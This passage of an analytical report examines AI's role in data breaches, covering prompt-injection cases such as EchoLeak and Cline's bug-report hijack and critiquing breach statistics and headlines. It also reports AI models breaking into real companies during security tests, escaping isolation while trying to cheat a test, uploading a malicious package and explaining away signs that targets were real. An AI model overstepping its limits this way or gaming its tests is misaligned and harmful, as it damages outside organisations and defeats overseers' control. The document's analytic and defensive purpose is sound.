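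Researchers have demonstrated many such attacks, but few confirmed breaches have followed. The security company Aim Security published the best-known demonstration, EchoLeak, in June 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's workplace assistant, Copilot, send internal data to an outsider when the recipient later asked it an unrelated question. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

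Cline, an AI coding tool, fared worse in February 2026. Its developers used an AI agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in a report's title could make the agent run commands, and that an attacker could then steal the keys for publishing new versions of Cline. Someone later used a stolen key to publish a version that quietly installed a different AI agent on users' machines. Users downloaded that version about 4,000 times before the developers withdrew it.

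| Case | What the AI system contributed | Would an ordinary program with the same access have allowed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | It held the stolen tokens | Yes |
| Binance, October 2026 | It helped the attackers reach two more computers | Probably |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 (demonstration) | It could follow instructions hidden in an email | No |
| Cline, February 2026 | It could follow instructions in a bug report | No |

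Even in Cline's case, excess permissions caused much of the damage. The developers had let the agent run commands while it read text from strangers, in a system where an attacker could reach the publishing keys. If the agent had only been able to label reports, a hijacker could have done little more than mislabel bugs. Developers can't yet reliably prevent prompt injection, so limiting what an agent can do is the more dependable protection.

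IBM's 2025 figures also point to ordinary security failures. Of the 600 organisations, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI, or about 76 organisations out of 78. This doesn't show that missing controls caused the breaches, because we would also need the figure for organisations whose AI systems were not breached. If 97% of those also lacked controls, the controls would have made no difference. But access controls, which determine who can use a system and what it can reach, are a basic security measure that companies needed long before they used AI.

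### AI agents that broke in without a criminal

In summer 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations during security tests. No criminal was involved, and nobody had asked the models to attack a real target.

OpenAI's case came to light first. In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know which model the agent ran on (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Within days, OpenAI said models it was testing were responsible. The models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability. Fortune (2026) reports that they were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

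Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 test runs and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In all three incidents, Claude was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left the connection open.

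In the case with the most serious impact, the fictional company had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional target, so it attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection that most Python software comes from. It was available for about an hour, and fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used its credentials to get further into its systems. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it identified the company as real.

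Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Meta disclosed a similar intrusion in August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributes it to a configuration error. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered real companies' systems during tests, and the Indian Express put the number of companies at three.

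There are only about ten known victims, compared with more than 22,000 breaches in Verizon's latest collection. The cases also aren't independent, and many may come from one supplier's set-up. The contractor Irregular built all four of Anthropic's tests, and OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) attributes Meta's case to a mistake by Irregular as well.

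#### Was the cause the set-up or the model?

Anthropic first described its cases as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the model's behaviour. It changed its view in September after a longer investigation, and now says that Claude tended to explain away evidence that its surroundings were real and was willing to do harm to finish its task. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

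The distinction affects how likely such breaches are outside a laboratory. If the open connection was the only cause, isolating tests better would prevent them. Anthropic thinks that proper isolation would have prevented its four cases, and that Claude is unlikely to behave this way when nobody has told it to conduct a cyberattack. But OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was meant to be isolated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also acknowledges that the UK's AI Security Institute saw Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. Companies increasingly give AI agents internet access and tasks that are hard to finish within the rules. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating Anthropic's cases.

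#### How to classify an intruder with no criminal behind it

At least some of these intrusions were breaches by the usual definition, because data was confirmed to have reached a company with no right to it. They fit awkwardly into Verizon's vocabulary for recording who was behind an incident and what they did. An AI model isn't a person or an organisation, so the party behind the intrusion would be the AI company, an outsider to the victim, and the action would be hacking. Motive is harder to classify, since the tester wanted neither money nor secrets from the victim. An analyst would probably have to choose "other" or "unknown".

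An analyst might instead classify the case as an error, because it began with someone's mistake in setting up a test. Verizon would then leave it out of its chart of how attackers first got in, which excludes breaches caused by errors. If the analyst classified it as hacking, it would appear in the chart under credential abuse or exploitation, as an ARTEX intrusion would. Neither classification would show that AI was involved.

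Databases of AI incidents do record the AI's part, but they are unreliable as counts of breaches. The AI Incident Database covers several of Anthropic's cases in a single entry. It dates the entry 30 July, when Anthropic published its findings, although the earliest of the three intrusions in those findings happened in April. The OECD's monitor has two entries for Meta's case, both with AI-written summaries. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage, while the other describes harm to property because the model altered the company's internal systems.

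These are the clearest cases so far in which AI was necessary to a breach. Without the models there would have been no intruder, whereas the Binance thieves would have wanted the money even without AI. But the victims' weaknesses were familiar. In Anthropic's first three cases, Claude used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login, and a criminal scanning the internet could have found the same openings. The two companies that Anthropic initially managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

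## Why do headlines claim more than the data show?

Verizon's 2026 breach report found that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale techniques that defenders already know how to detect, and it called for "refinement, not revolution" in defence. Within three days of publication, some outlets were reporting that AI had helped hackers in 31% of breaches. That claim resulted from several small, successive changes in wording.

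### From the report to the headline

The 31% is the share of breaches that began with exploitation, whether or not the attackers used AI. Verizon's list of the ways attackers get in has no category for AI, so nobody can tell from it how many of those breaches involved AI.

In its press release of 19 May 2026, Verizon said that 31% of all breaches start with exploitation "in an AI world" and that AI is "fundamentally reshaping the cybersecurity industry". It also acknowledged that the data came from 2025, before the latest models.

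Reuters covered the release the same week. Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*, an early version of the story, called the exploited flaws "AI-detected vulnerabilities", although Verizon has no data on how anyone found them. A later version, NewsTimes' *AI-related data breaches surging, Verizon report says* (2026), dropped that phrase but kept "AI-related" in the headline. Verizon didn't count AI-related breaches, so its data can't show that they surged. Further down, the story did quote the analysts' finding about familiar techniques and mention that the report doesn't cover Mythos.

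Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* overstated the data most, claiming in its headline that AI helped hackers exploit flaws in 31% of recent breaches. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, published nearly the same headline on 22 May, citing Hackread. The text of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) contradicts that headline by correctly giving 31% as the share of breaches in which hackers exploited flaws, with or without AI.

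Verizon also claims in the press release that AI has cut the time to exploit known flaws "from months to mere hours". The release gives no sample or method for this. Some attackers do move within hours, but in VulnCheck's data for 2025 the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation was 120 days. Matthew Hartman of Merlin Group, a security business, told Hackread that the report "confirms" the fall from months to hours. A reader who saw the claim in the press release, in Reuters and in Hackread might think that three sources supported it, but Verizon was the source each time.

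Verizon made smaller slips too. In the report, the median banned Claude user sought AI help with 15 techniques, but Verizon's web page for the report gives this figure as "15%". Verizon also wrote in its press release that the success of deception by phone and text "is up 40%", which sounds like a rise over time, but the figure compares phone and text simulations with email simulations in the same data.

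Verizon's report also contains a much stronger claim about AI. In a guest appendix, three members of the US Secret Service write that agentic AI "doesn't just scale up old tricks, it invents new ones", but they give no cases or figures. Verizon's analysts found no evidence for this claim, though their data can't disprove it because their method couldn't detect an entirely new technique. A journalist could accurately cite the report for either the Secret Service claim or the analysts' finding.

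### Four more claims

Other companies and researchers have published figures that circulate as widely as Verizon's. The security company CrowdStrike reported that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their attacks by 89% in 2025. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), the press release for its latest yearly study of breach costs, announced a 56% increase in such breaches. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Is Running Cyber Attacks, Says Report*, reports Check Point's claim that AI now runs whole operations. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI.

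| Claim | What was counted | Out of what | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike: up 89% | Attacks in 2025 by groups classed as AI-enabled | The same count for 2024; news reports give neither number | Presumably CrowdStrike's own tracking of attackers |
| IBM, 2025: 16% | Breaches in which attackers reportedly used AI | 600 breached organisations, or only those with malicious breaches | Interviews with the victims |
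| IBM, 2026: 25%, up 56% | The same | Malicious breaches among 602 organisations | Interviews with the victims |
| Check Point: AI runs whole operations | In the reported example, one attacker who breached nine Mexican government agencies | No total given | Case evidence and threat intelligence |
| Siegel and colleagues: 81% | 2,272 attacks by eight gangs | 2,811 ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024 | Classing whole gangs as AI-enabled |

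### Growth from an unknown base

An 89% rise in attacks by AI-enabled groups could mean 89 extra attacks or 89,000. It could also happen without any group attacking more often. Suppose CrowdStrike tracked 100 groups that each carried out 20 attacks a year, and saw signs of AI use in 10 of them in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Attacks by AI-enabled groups would rise from 200 to 380, or 90%, while the total stayed at 2,000. Once every group has used AI, the figure will only measure growth in total attacks.

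The rise would be more informative if CrowdStrike had followed the same groups through both years. CrowdStrike would still need to compare them with groups that don't use AI, because a general increase in ransomware would raise the numbers for both.

Growth from a small base can look dramatic, as in Check Point's data on companies' own use of AI. Mousicos reports that the share of high-risk prompts (requests to AI tools that could expose company data) doubled in a year to 4%, which means the share of other prompts fell from about 98% to 96%. Still, for a company whose staff send a million prompts a month, that is about 20,000 more high-risk prompts each month.

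### Using AI and depending on it

The MIT figure counts all of a gang's attacks as AI-driven if there is any sign that the gang used AI. Siegel and colleagues classed eight ransomware gangs as AI-enabled, including LockBit (815 attacks), RansomHub (548) and Akira (314). A LockBit break-in with a stolen password and ordinary malware would therefore count toward the 80%.

The evidence for the labels was also thin. For four of the gangs, which account for three-quarters of the 2,272 attacks, the paper cites CISA advisories. None of them mentions AI, according to *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025). For Akira, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a prediction about the year after the study period. Of the eight titles cited, only the one for FunkSec describes a gang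 as already AI-powered. FunkSec carried out 74 attacks, 2.6% of the total.

The wording became stronger in stages, as it did with Verizon's report. The paper's table lists attacks "linked to AI-enabled Threat Actors", but in its summary, AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks. MIT Sloan then ran a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. In trade coverage, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

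The paper is dated 10 April 2025, and its figure spread for months before security researchers publicly criticized it in late October. Kevin Beaumont, who investigates security incidents, called it "absolutely ridiculous". Among other things, Siegel and colleagues had described WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks of self-spreading malware from 2017, as AI-powered attacks. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, mocked the paper's methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October. It also gave the blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

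Check Point's claim has better evidence, but that evidence supports a narrower claim. In the Mexican case, a person used two commercial AI products, Claude Code and GPT-4.1, to break into the agencies. Mousicos's statement that "AI is now operating entire cyber attacks" leaves out that person, who set up the tools and presumably chose the targets. The case does show that AI can do much of the hands-on work, as the ARTEX attacks showed on a larger scale. It doesn't show how common such attacks are, because Mousicos doesn't give the total number of attacks for comparison.

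### Asking the victims

IBM's figures come from interviews by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm that IBM sponsors. For the 2025 edition, Ponemon interviewed 3,470 people with firsthand knowledge of the breaches at 600 organisations, about six at each, including chief executives and heads of finance as well as security staff. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) hedges in its summary, stating that 16% of breaches "reportedly" involved attackers using AI.

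Interviewees are a good source for what a breach cost, but a poor one for whether the attacker used AI, which even investigators can seldom establish. The most common use of AI reported that year was to generate phishing messages, at 37% of the AI cases, and a head of finance has no reliable way to tell an AI-written email from one written by a competent criminal. Deepfake impersonation, at 35%, is easier to recognise if the victim remembers a strange video call.

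The 56% increase appears to come from comparing the 2025 edition's 16% with the 2026 edition's 25%, since 25 is 56% more than 16. But IBM described the 16% as a share of data breaches and the 25% as a share of malicious ones. Only 51% of the breaches in the 2025 edition were malicious, and the rest came from human error or IT failure. The comparison gives opposite results depending on what the 16% refers to:

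| If the 16% was a share of | AI-enabled breaches, 2025 edition | Share of malicious breaches, 2025 edition | Share of malicious breaches, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious breaches | 49 of 306 | 16% | 25% |
| All breaches | 96 of 600 | 31% | 25% |

The first reading is more likely, because Ponemon presumably asked the same question in the same way both years. If about half the breaches were again malicious in 2026, the number that victims reported as AI-enabled rose from about 49 to about 77. That is a real increase in reports, but only by about 28 organisations, and it could also reflect a year of news about AI attacks, which would make people more likely to suspect one.

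IBM's announcements then presented this survey result as a count of attacks. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) stated that AI-driven attacks had "surged 56% globally", and changed "AI-enabled" to "AI generated" in its title. A news report by Davison (2026), *AI is driving more breaches, at an average cost of $6m*, also claimed that AI was increasing the number of breaches. IBM's study can't show whether there were more breaches, because Ponemon recruits about 600 breached organisations every year, however many breaches occur.

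#### The $6 million breach

IBM reports that AI-enabled breaches cost an average of $6 million, against $4.99 million for all breaches. The difference of about $1 million could reflect which organizations were attacked rather than any effect of AI. In the same study, 62% of AI-driven attacks hit critical infrastructure, with the highest concentrations in financial services and energy. Breaches at financial firms, with or without AI, cost $6.3 million on average. If attackers tend to use AI against these firms, AI-enabled breaches would cost more on average even if AI made no difference to the damage.

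Abnormal AI, an email-security company, quotes a more useful comparison from the same report. AI-driven malicious breaches cost $6.04 million, about $1 million more than those without AI. The comparison excludes accidental breaches, which cost less, but it doesn't adjust for the kind of victim.

A second figure of $6 million adds to the confusion. On IBM's web page for its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), $6 million is the average cost of a model inversion attack, in which someone extracts the data used to train the victim's AI model. The press release's $6 million is for attacks that criminals carried out with AI. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) mistakenly gave $6 million as the average for all breaches, up from $4.99 million a year earlier. That average was $4.99 million, up from $4.44 million.

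Some surveys include no questions about incidents. Gooding describes one that CrowdStrike sponsored, in which 38% of 1,100 security leaders named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. CSO Online reported this under a headline that called the concern justified. The threat analyst Harlan Carvey objected that such surveys measure what security leaders fear, and those leaders read the same headlines as everyone else.

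### Sellers and buyers

Most of these figures come from companies that sell protection against the threat they measure. Two of the four MIT authors worked for Safe Security, which sells an AI-driven product for measuring cyber risk, and the paper urged companies to adopt AI to manage that risk. IBM's web page puts its figures for AI-driven attacks beside a claim that extensive use of AI in security saves $1.93 million per breach, followed by advice on what to secure. The claimed saving has the same weakness as the $6 million figure, because organisations that can afford extensive AI security probably differ from the rest in other ways.

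Vendors also drew different lessons from the same Verizon report in comments to Hackread. Trey Ford of Bugcrowd, which organises continuous security testing by outside researchers, concluded that "point-in-time testing cannot keep pace". Mika Aalto of Hoxhunt, which trains employees to spot phishing, stressed fundamentals and security culture. Both may be right, but each recommended something close to what their company sells.

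Customers can also have reasons to welcome alarming figures. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes IBM's study as the one security teams "quietly use to justify next year's budget". In a follow-up survey in May 2026, IBM found that 85% of organisations planned to spend more on security after learning what the most advanced AI models could do, compared with 64% of the original group after their own breach. The follow-up reached 456 of the 602 organisations, and those most worried about AI may have been more likely to reply, but news about AI seems to lead organisations to plan more spending at least as often as a breach does.

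A commercial interest doesn't make a figure wrong. Mandiant, Sophos and Verizon also sell security services, and their data support most of the doubts about AI's role. It matters more whether outsiders can check the claim. CrowdStrike's account of the ARTEX attacks separated confirmed cases from weaker ones and described what the agents did. Press reports of its 89% figure included no comparable detail.

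### Sceptical headlines go out of date

Headlines that play AI down can mislead too. Checkmarx's *Fears of Advanced AI Attacks Haven’t Materialized, but There’s Still a Threat* (October 2026) relied on breach data from Mandiant, Verizon and Microsoft, but Mandiant's and Verizon's yearly figures end in 2025. By the time the article came out, AI agents had already carried out the six-hour credential theft and the first ARTEX attacks. Checkmarx sells security software, so a commercial interest doesn't always lead to alarming headlines.

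Verizon's analysts warned that their assessment of AI "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published". *The Risk Remains (Mostly) the Same* (2026) is an annual incident report by lawyers and analysts, published on the legal news site Mondaq. AI's role looked limited when they began analysing their cases in December 2025, but by March 2026 they thought it had "clearly passed a tipping point". The title is still cautious, so anyone who read only that would have missed the warning.

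Beaumont's criticism of the MIT paper is also dated. In October 2025, Beaumont reported never having seen an "AI ransomware" incident, and other responders agreed. In May 2026, Sophos found an attacker inside a customer's network who was using about a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against three companies' security products. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes nearly 80 software modules and more than 70 ways of avoiding detection. The same attacker later used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware. Beaumont was right about the paper, which covered 2023 and 2024, but the remark no longer describes ransomware accurately.

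A breach table would probably list the Sophos case as ordinary ransomware, so AI's absence from such tables doesn't prove that attackers didn't use it.

THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) comes closer to the evidence than most headlines, though it too rests on vendors' research, released around a security conference in August. Even "accelerating" goes a little beyond some of that research. The article reports that attackers now often move from the first machine they enter to others in under 30 minutes. Attackers were already getting faster before they had AI agents, so the speed alone doesn't show that AI was responsible.

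## How late are breach figures, and how much AI use do investigators miss?

When Verizon published its 2026 breach report on 19 May, the newest breaches it covered were more than six months old and the oldest more than eighteen. Yearly figures always run about this far behind. Waiting another year will help with the delay, but the figures will still leave out many breaches and seldom record whether the attackers used AI.

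### From break-in to published figure

Suppose the break-in at the invented plumbing wholesaler happens in April 2026 and nobody notices until a ransom demand arrives in May. The wholesaler's insurer sends investigators, who finish in June. That winter the insurer passes an anonymous record to Verizon, whose analysts convert it to a common format, check it and add it to their data. Their software reruns the whole analysis every night for about two months as records come in. The break-in is first counted in the published figures in about May 2027, thirteen months after it happened.

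The time before anyone notices a breach varies most from case to case. The median dwell time in Mandiant's cases fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to long-running espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who take jobs under false identities to earn money for their government. The median for each group was 122 days, and several of the workers went unnoticed for more than a year.

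Dwell time also depends on who raises the alarm.

| Who noticed first, 2025 | Share of Mandiant's cases | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 9 days |
| An outsider, such as the police or a security company | 34% | 25 days |
| The attackers, usually by sending a ransom note | 14% | 7 days |

AI could shorten or lengthen dwell time. A gang that uses it to work faster sends its ransom note sooner, while an attacker who uses it to hide, as most of the people Anthropic banned were trying to do, stays longer. The rise from 11 days to 14 is therefore very weak evidence about AI's effect. The median also depends heavily on the mix of cases. Sophos, whose cases mostly involve smaller victims, reports a median of three days.

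For an ordinary criminal break-in, two weeks is a small part of the thirteen months. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the reporting window to close and for the analysts to finish.

### If the causes had changed in May 2026

Verizon's 2027 edition should cover 1 November 2025 to 31 October 2026. Suppose better AI tools raised exploitation's share of breaches from 31% to 45% on 1 May 2026, while the number of breaches per month stayed the same.

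| Edition | Reporting window | Months after the jump | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Nov 2024 – Oct 2025 | 0 | 31% |
| Spring 2027 | Nov 2025 – Oct 2026 | 6 | 38% |
| Spring 2028 | Nov 2026 – Oct 2027 | 12 | 45% |

The share would have jumped once, two years before the 2028 edition, and stayed at its new level. But the 2027 edition would show a rise of seven points, down from eleven the year before, and a reader might decide that exploitation was levelling off. Another seven-point rise in the 2028 edition would then look like a steady climb.

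Mandiant counts by calendar year, so its 2026 figure would cover eight months after the jump instead of six. A fourteen-point jump would appear as a rise of about nine points. The two firms would seem to disagree, although both had measured the same thing correctly.

Breach figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has found yet. Based on Mandiant's dwell times for 2025, about 12% of intrusions that began on 1 May would still be undetected when the window closed on 31 October, as would 38% of those that began on 1 October and 58% of those that began a week before the close. Espionage takes longer to detect, with a median dwell time of 122 days, so half of the espionage intrusions that began on 1 July would still be undetected on 31 October.

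The 122-day median is probably too low because it covers only intrusions that someone eventually found. Verizon keeps collecting records into the winter, so its figures will include some late discoveries. They will leave out a case discovered the following June, because the figures for that window will already have been published.

The effect on the 2027 headline figure would probably be small. If a tenth of the breaches after 1 May were missing at random, the figure would be 37.6% instead of 38%. It would fall further if most of the missing cases began with exploitation, as espionage cases usually do.

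#### What falls on either side of the line

The 2027 edition could also show a rise that has nothing to do with the spring models. In December 2025 attackers began mass exploitation of React2Shell, a flaw in a popular component for building websites. Verizon describes the campaign in the 2026 edition's month-by-month review, but that edition's data window had closed five weeks earlier, so the 31% includes none of the victims. They will first appear in the spring 2027 figures, and readers could easily attribute the rise to AI models that did not exist when the attacks began. Mandiant's 2025 figures run to the end of December and already include some of these cases.

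The autumn's AI-run attacks came late in the window. The first known ARTEX attacks date from August 2026. CrowdStrike published its account of one operator's campaign on 29 October, and Google Threat Intelligence Group published advice on recovering from such intrusions the next day, one day before the window was due to close. The next edition can therefore cover at most about three months of ARTEX attacks, and investigators will have found only some of the late ones.

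### Which breaches get counted

In an appendix to the 2026 edition of Verizon's report, the risk consultant Tony Martin-Vegue lists what has to happen before a breach can appear in the report. The attack must succeed, someone must notice it, a contributor must have a record of it, and the record must meet a quality standard. Each condition could leave some AI use out of the data.

The first removes failures, so most of the ARTEX operator's 200 or so targets will leave no mark on any breach table.

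TechTarget's *AI attacks lack stealth* (2026) reports that most AI attacks are noisy, but some Chinese hackers now run slow, quiet ones to avoid detection. Because responders will tend to find the noisy attacks and miss the quiet ones, they may wrongly conclude that AI makes attackers clumsy.

To count an incident as a breach, Verizon also needs confirmation that data reached an outsider. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in only 40% of its 2025 investigations. Some of the other 60% were surely interrupted break-ins or intrusions with another purpose. In others, the attackers may have taken data and deleted the traces, or the logs may not have gone back far enough. Verizon would leave all of these out of its breach figures.

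Verizon's quality standard matters less here because confirmed breaches are exempt from the usual minimum of seven recorded details. Every case still needs at least one known type of action, so Verizon excludes breaches with no explanation.

The last condition, that the record reaches a contributor, can exclude whole campaigns from the data. In 2025, Google's researchers opened files on 83 campaigns and eight wider events, in which unrelated groups attacked in similar ways at the same time. Google's responders at Mandiant investigated incidents in 35 of the campaigns and six of the events, 45% of the total. Other firms will have handled some of the rest, but their records may not go to Verizon.

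#### The unknowns

Verizon and Mandiant both leave out breaches with no known way in, which is harmless if those breaches resemble the explained ones. Suppose investigators look at 1,000 breaches and find the way in for 700, of which 217 began with exploitation. The published figure would be 31%, but exploitation's true share would be about 40% if it was behind 60% of the 300 unexplained breaches, and about 25% if it was behind only 10% of them.

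It isn't clear whether 31% is too low or too high. Attackers who exploit network devices with poor logs may leave less evidence than those who send emails, which would make the figure too low. But a login with a stolen password can look exactly like an employee's, which would make it too high.

Verizon's stated margin of error, at most 0.9 percentage points for breaches, accounts for chance but not for any of these filters. Its analysts describe their work as exploratory, claim only correlation, and say that proving causes is best left to randomised trials. Nobody is going to run a trial that gives AI to some criminals and withholds it from others, so any claim that AI changed the causes of breaches has to rest on weaker evidence, such as timing.

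### Victims see one half, AI companies the other

Showing that AI helped with a particular breach usually requires matching the victim's case file with the AI company's record of what the attacker asked for, which is rarely possible. Verizon tells its contributors to omit anything that could identify a victim. Its analysts say that even if they had private information about a famous breach, they could not match it to their dataset.

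When a criminal asks a chatbot for a script and runs it elsewhere, the AI company doesn't see what happens next. The 2025 espionage campaign GTG-1002 was an exception because Claude itself ran the commands, so Anthropic's records covered the attack as well as the request.

#### What finished code gives away

Suppose the wholesaler's intruder copied the database with a forty-line script. The intruder could have written it, bought it, found it on a forum or asked a chatbot for it, and the file might look the same in every case. Google attributed the zero-day script of May 2026 to AI because of its textbook-style notes, which a careful criminal could have deleted in a minute.

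It is no easier to tell whether AI wrote an email. Verizon's analysts joke in a footnote that staff should stop checking suspicious messages for typos and start checking for em dashes. Speed is also a weak clue, because 1,500 commands an hour is too fast for a person typing but could come from an ordinary script.

Attackers leave the best evidence of AI use when they use it during the break-in itself, as the ARTEX operator did. Mandiant could read the prompts of QUIETVAULT, a password stealer that used its victims' own AI tools, because the malware contained them.

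But most of the AI use that Anthropic recorded happens earlier, on the attacker's own computer. Responders are therefore most likely to see the least common uses of AI, and will see AI-run attacks much more often than AI-assisted ones.

#### Nowhere to write it down

Even when an investigator is sure that an attacker used AI, that finding can be missing from published breach figures. VERIS, the vocabulary Verizon uses to record incidents, sorts actions into malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. It has no established field for the attacker's use of AI. This is sensible because VERIS records what the attacker did, and AI is a means of doing it. But a responder's detailed account of an attack involving a group of AI agents may reach Verizon only as "hacking" and "stolen credentials".

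### How two honest counts can differ tenfold

The missing evidence makes investigators undercount AI use. Surveys of victims can overcount it, because people may suspect AI where none was used. Two invented cases, each starting with 1,000 breaches, show how large the errors can be.

In one scenario, attackers used AI in 30% of the breaches, and usable traces survive in 5% of those. In the other, attackers used AI in 10%. A survey company asks staff at the victim organisations, who recognise half of the breaches that involved AI and wrongly suspect AI in a tenth of the rest.

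| | Investigators' case files | Survey of victims |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attackers really used AI | 300 | 100 |
| Correctly identified | 15 | 50 |
| Wrongly identified | 0 | 90 |
| Reported as involving AI | 15 (1.5%) | 140 (14%) |

The survey shows about nine times as much AI use as the case files, although attackers used AI three times as often in the breaches that the investigators studied as in those the survey covered. Of the survey's 140 AI cases, 90 did not involve AI. These mistakes outnumber the correct cases because far more breaches happened without AI, which left more chances for a wrong answer.

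If both methods were applied to the same 1,000 breaches, and attackers had used AI in 30% of them, the case files would still show 1.5% and the survey would show 22% (150 correct reports of AI use and 70 wrong ones). A sceptic could cite the first figure and an alarmist the second, both in good faith, but both figures would be too low.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If responders learned what to look for and found traces in 10% of AI cases instead of 5%, their figure would double to 3% without any change in what attackers did. In the survey, a real doubling of AI use from 10% to 20% would raise the reported share only from 14% to 18%. But if a year of news about AI attacks led staff to wrongly suspect AI in a fifth of the cases that didn't involve it, instead of a tenth, the reported share would rise by nearly two thirds, from 14% to 23%, even without a change in AI use.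 The increase in IBM's survey, from 16% to 25%, was proportionally slightly smaller. Suspicion alone could therefore produce an increase the size of IBM's, though this doesn't show that it did.

The error rates in these examples are guesses, because nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Security companies could measure them using the practice break-ins they already stage for clients. They could run some with AI agents and some without, then see how often investigators who hadn't been told which were which could tell the difference.

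### Attempts to record AI use

The shared vocabulary is starting to change. When Guru and colleagues published their study in June 2026, MITRE ATT&CK had no entry for an AI agent running a whole attack. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20, released on 13 October, adds techniques that focus on AI or that AI makes possible. The new version also has an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, probably the one Check Point used as its example of AI running whole operations.

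This gives investigators a standard way to record what they find. Guru and colleagues wanted categories that cut across the catalogue and describe how an agent chains techniques together, and this may do only part of that. An analyst who records an AI technique for one step of an attack still hasn't recorded who was making the decisions.

The new entries will also make it harder to compare years. MITRE released them eighteen days before the end of Verizon's window, so investigators wrote up nearly all of that year's cases without them. Once the entries are widely used, the number of recorded AI techniques will rise from almost nothing, even if attackers' behavior doesn't change. Verizon's new category for pretexting caused a milder version of this problem.

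#### Reporting by law

Governments can reduce the selection problem by requiring victims to report. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a more detailed incident form that CISA released on 9 November. On the form, victims report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and use ATT&CK's terms for the activity they observed. This could let them report the new AI techniques, though AI isn't one of the four main headings.

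For now only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. A law called CIRCIA will extend the duty to critical infrastructure organisations, such as power and water companies. They would have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there in November. Mascellino notes that CISA hasn't said whether it will use the new form for these reports.

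Compulsory reports would bring in cases that no security firm or insurer now passes on, and they would arrive within days instead of months. They would not shorten dwell time, because the 72 hours begin only when the victim has good reason to believe that an incident happened. Three days later, few victims will know how the attackers got in, let alone whether they used AI. Answers to a question about AI on a first report would therefore be the same sort of guesses that surveys collect, unless CISA also asked for the evidence and followed up after the investigation. Many small firms, probably including the plumbing wholesaler, would not have to report anything.

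#### Looking for the attackers' machines

Researchers can also search the internet for attackers' tools, without relying on victims or AI companies. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with exposed copies of ARTEX, an offensive AI tool. Check Point counted 1,608 live, open systems, which is close enough to suggest that both counts are roughly right about what is visible. *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) describes the Censys findings as a sign that use of ARTEX could be spreading far beyond the known attacks.

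Such scans take days, where breach reports take a year, and they don't depend on anyone's guess about who wrote a script. But they count machines running these tools, some of which will belong to legitimate testers, and they become evidence about breaches only when someone connects a machine to a victim. A responder who finds one of the addresses a scan found in a victim's logs has good reason to suspect an AI agent, even if the files left behind look ordinary. The method fails when the attacker hides the control panel or sends the traffic through somebody else's computer, as the agents did in the six-hour credential theft.

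## Which signals would show that AI has changed the causes of breaches?

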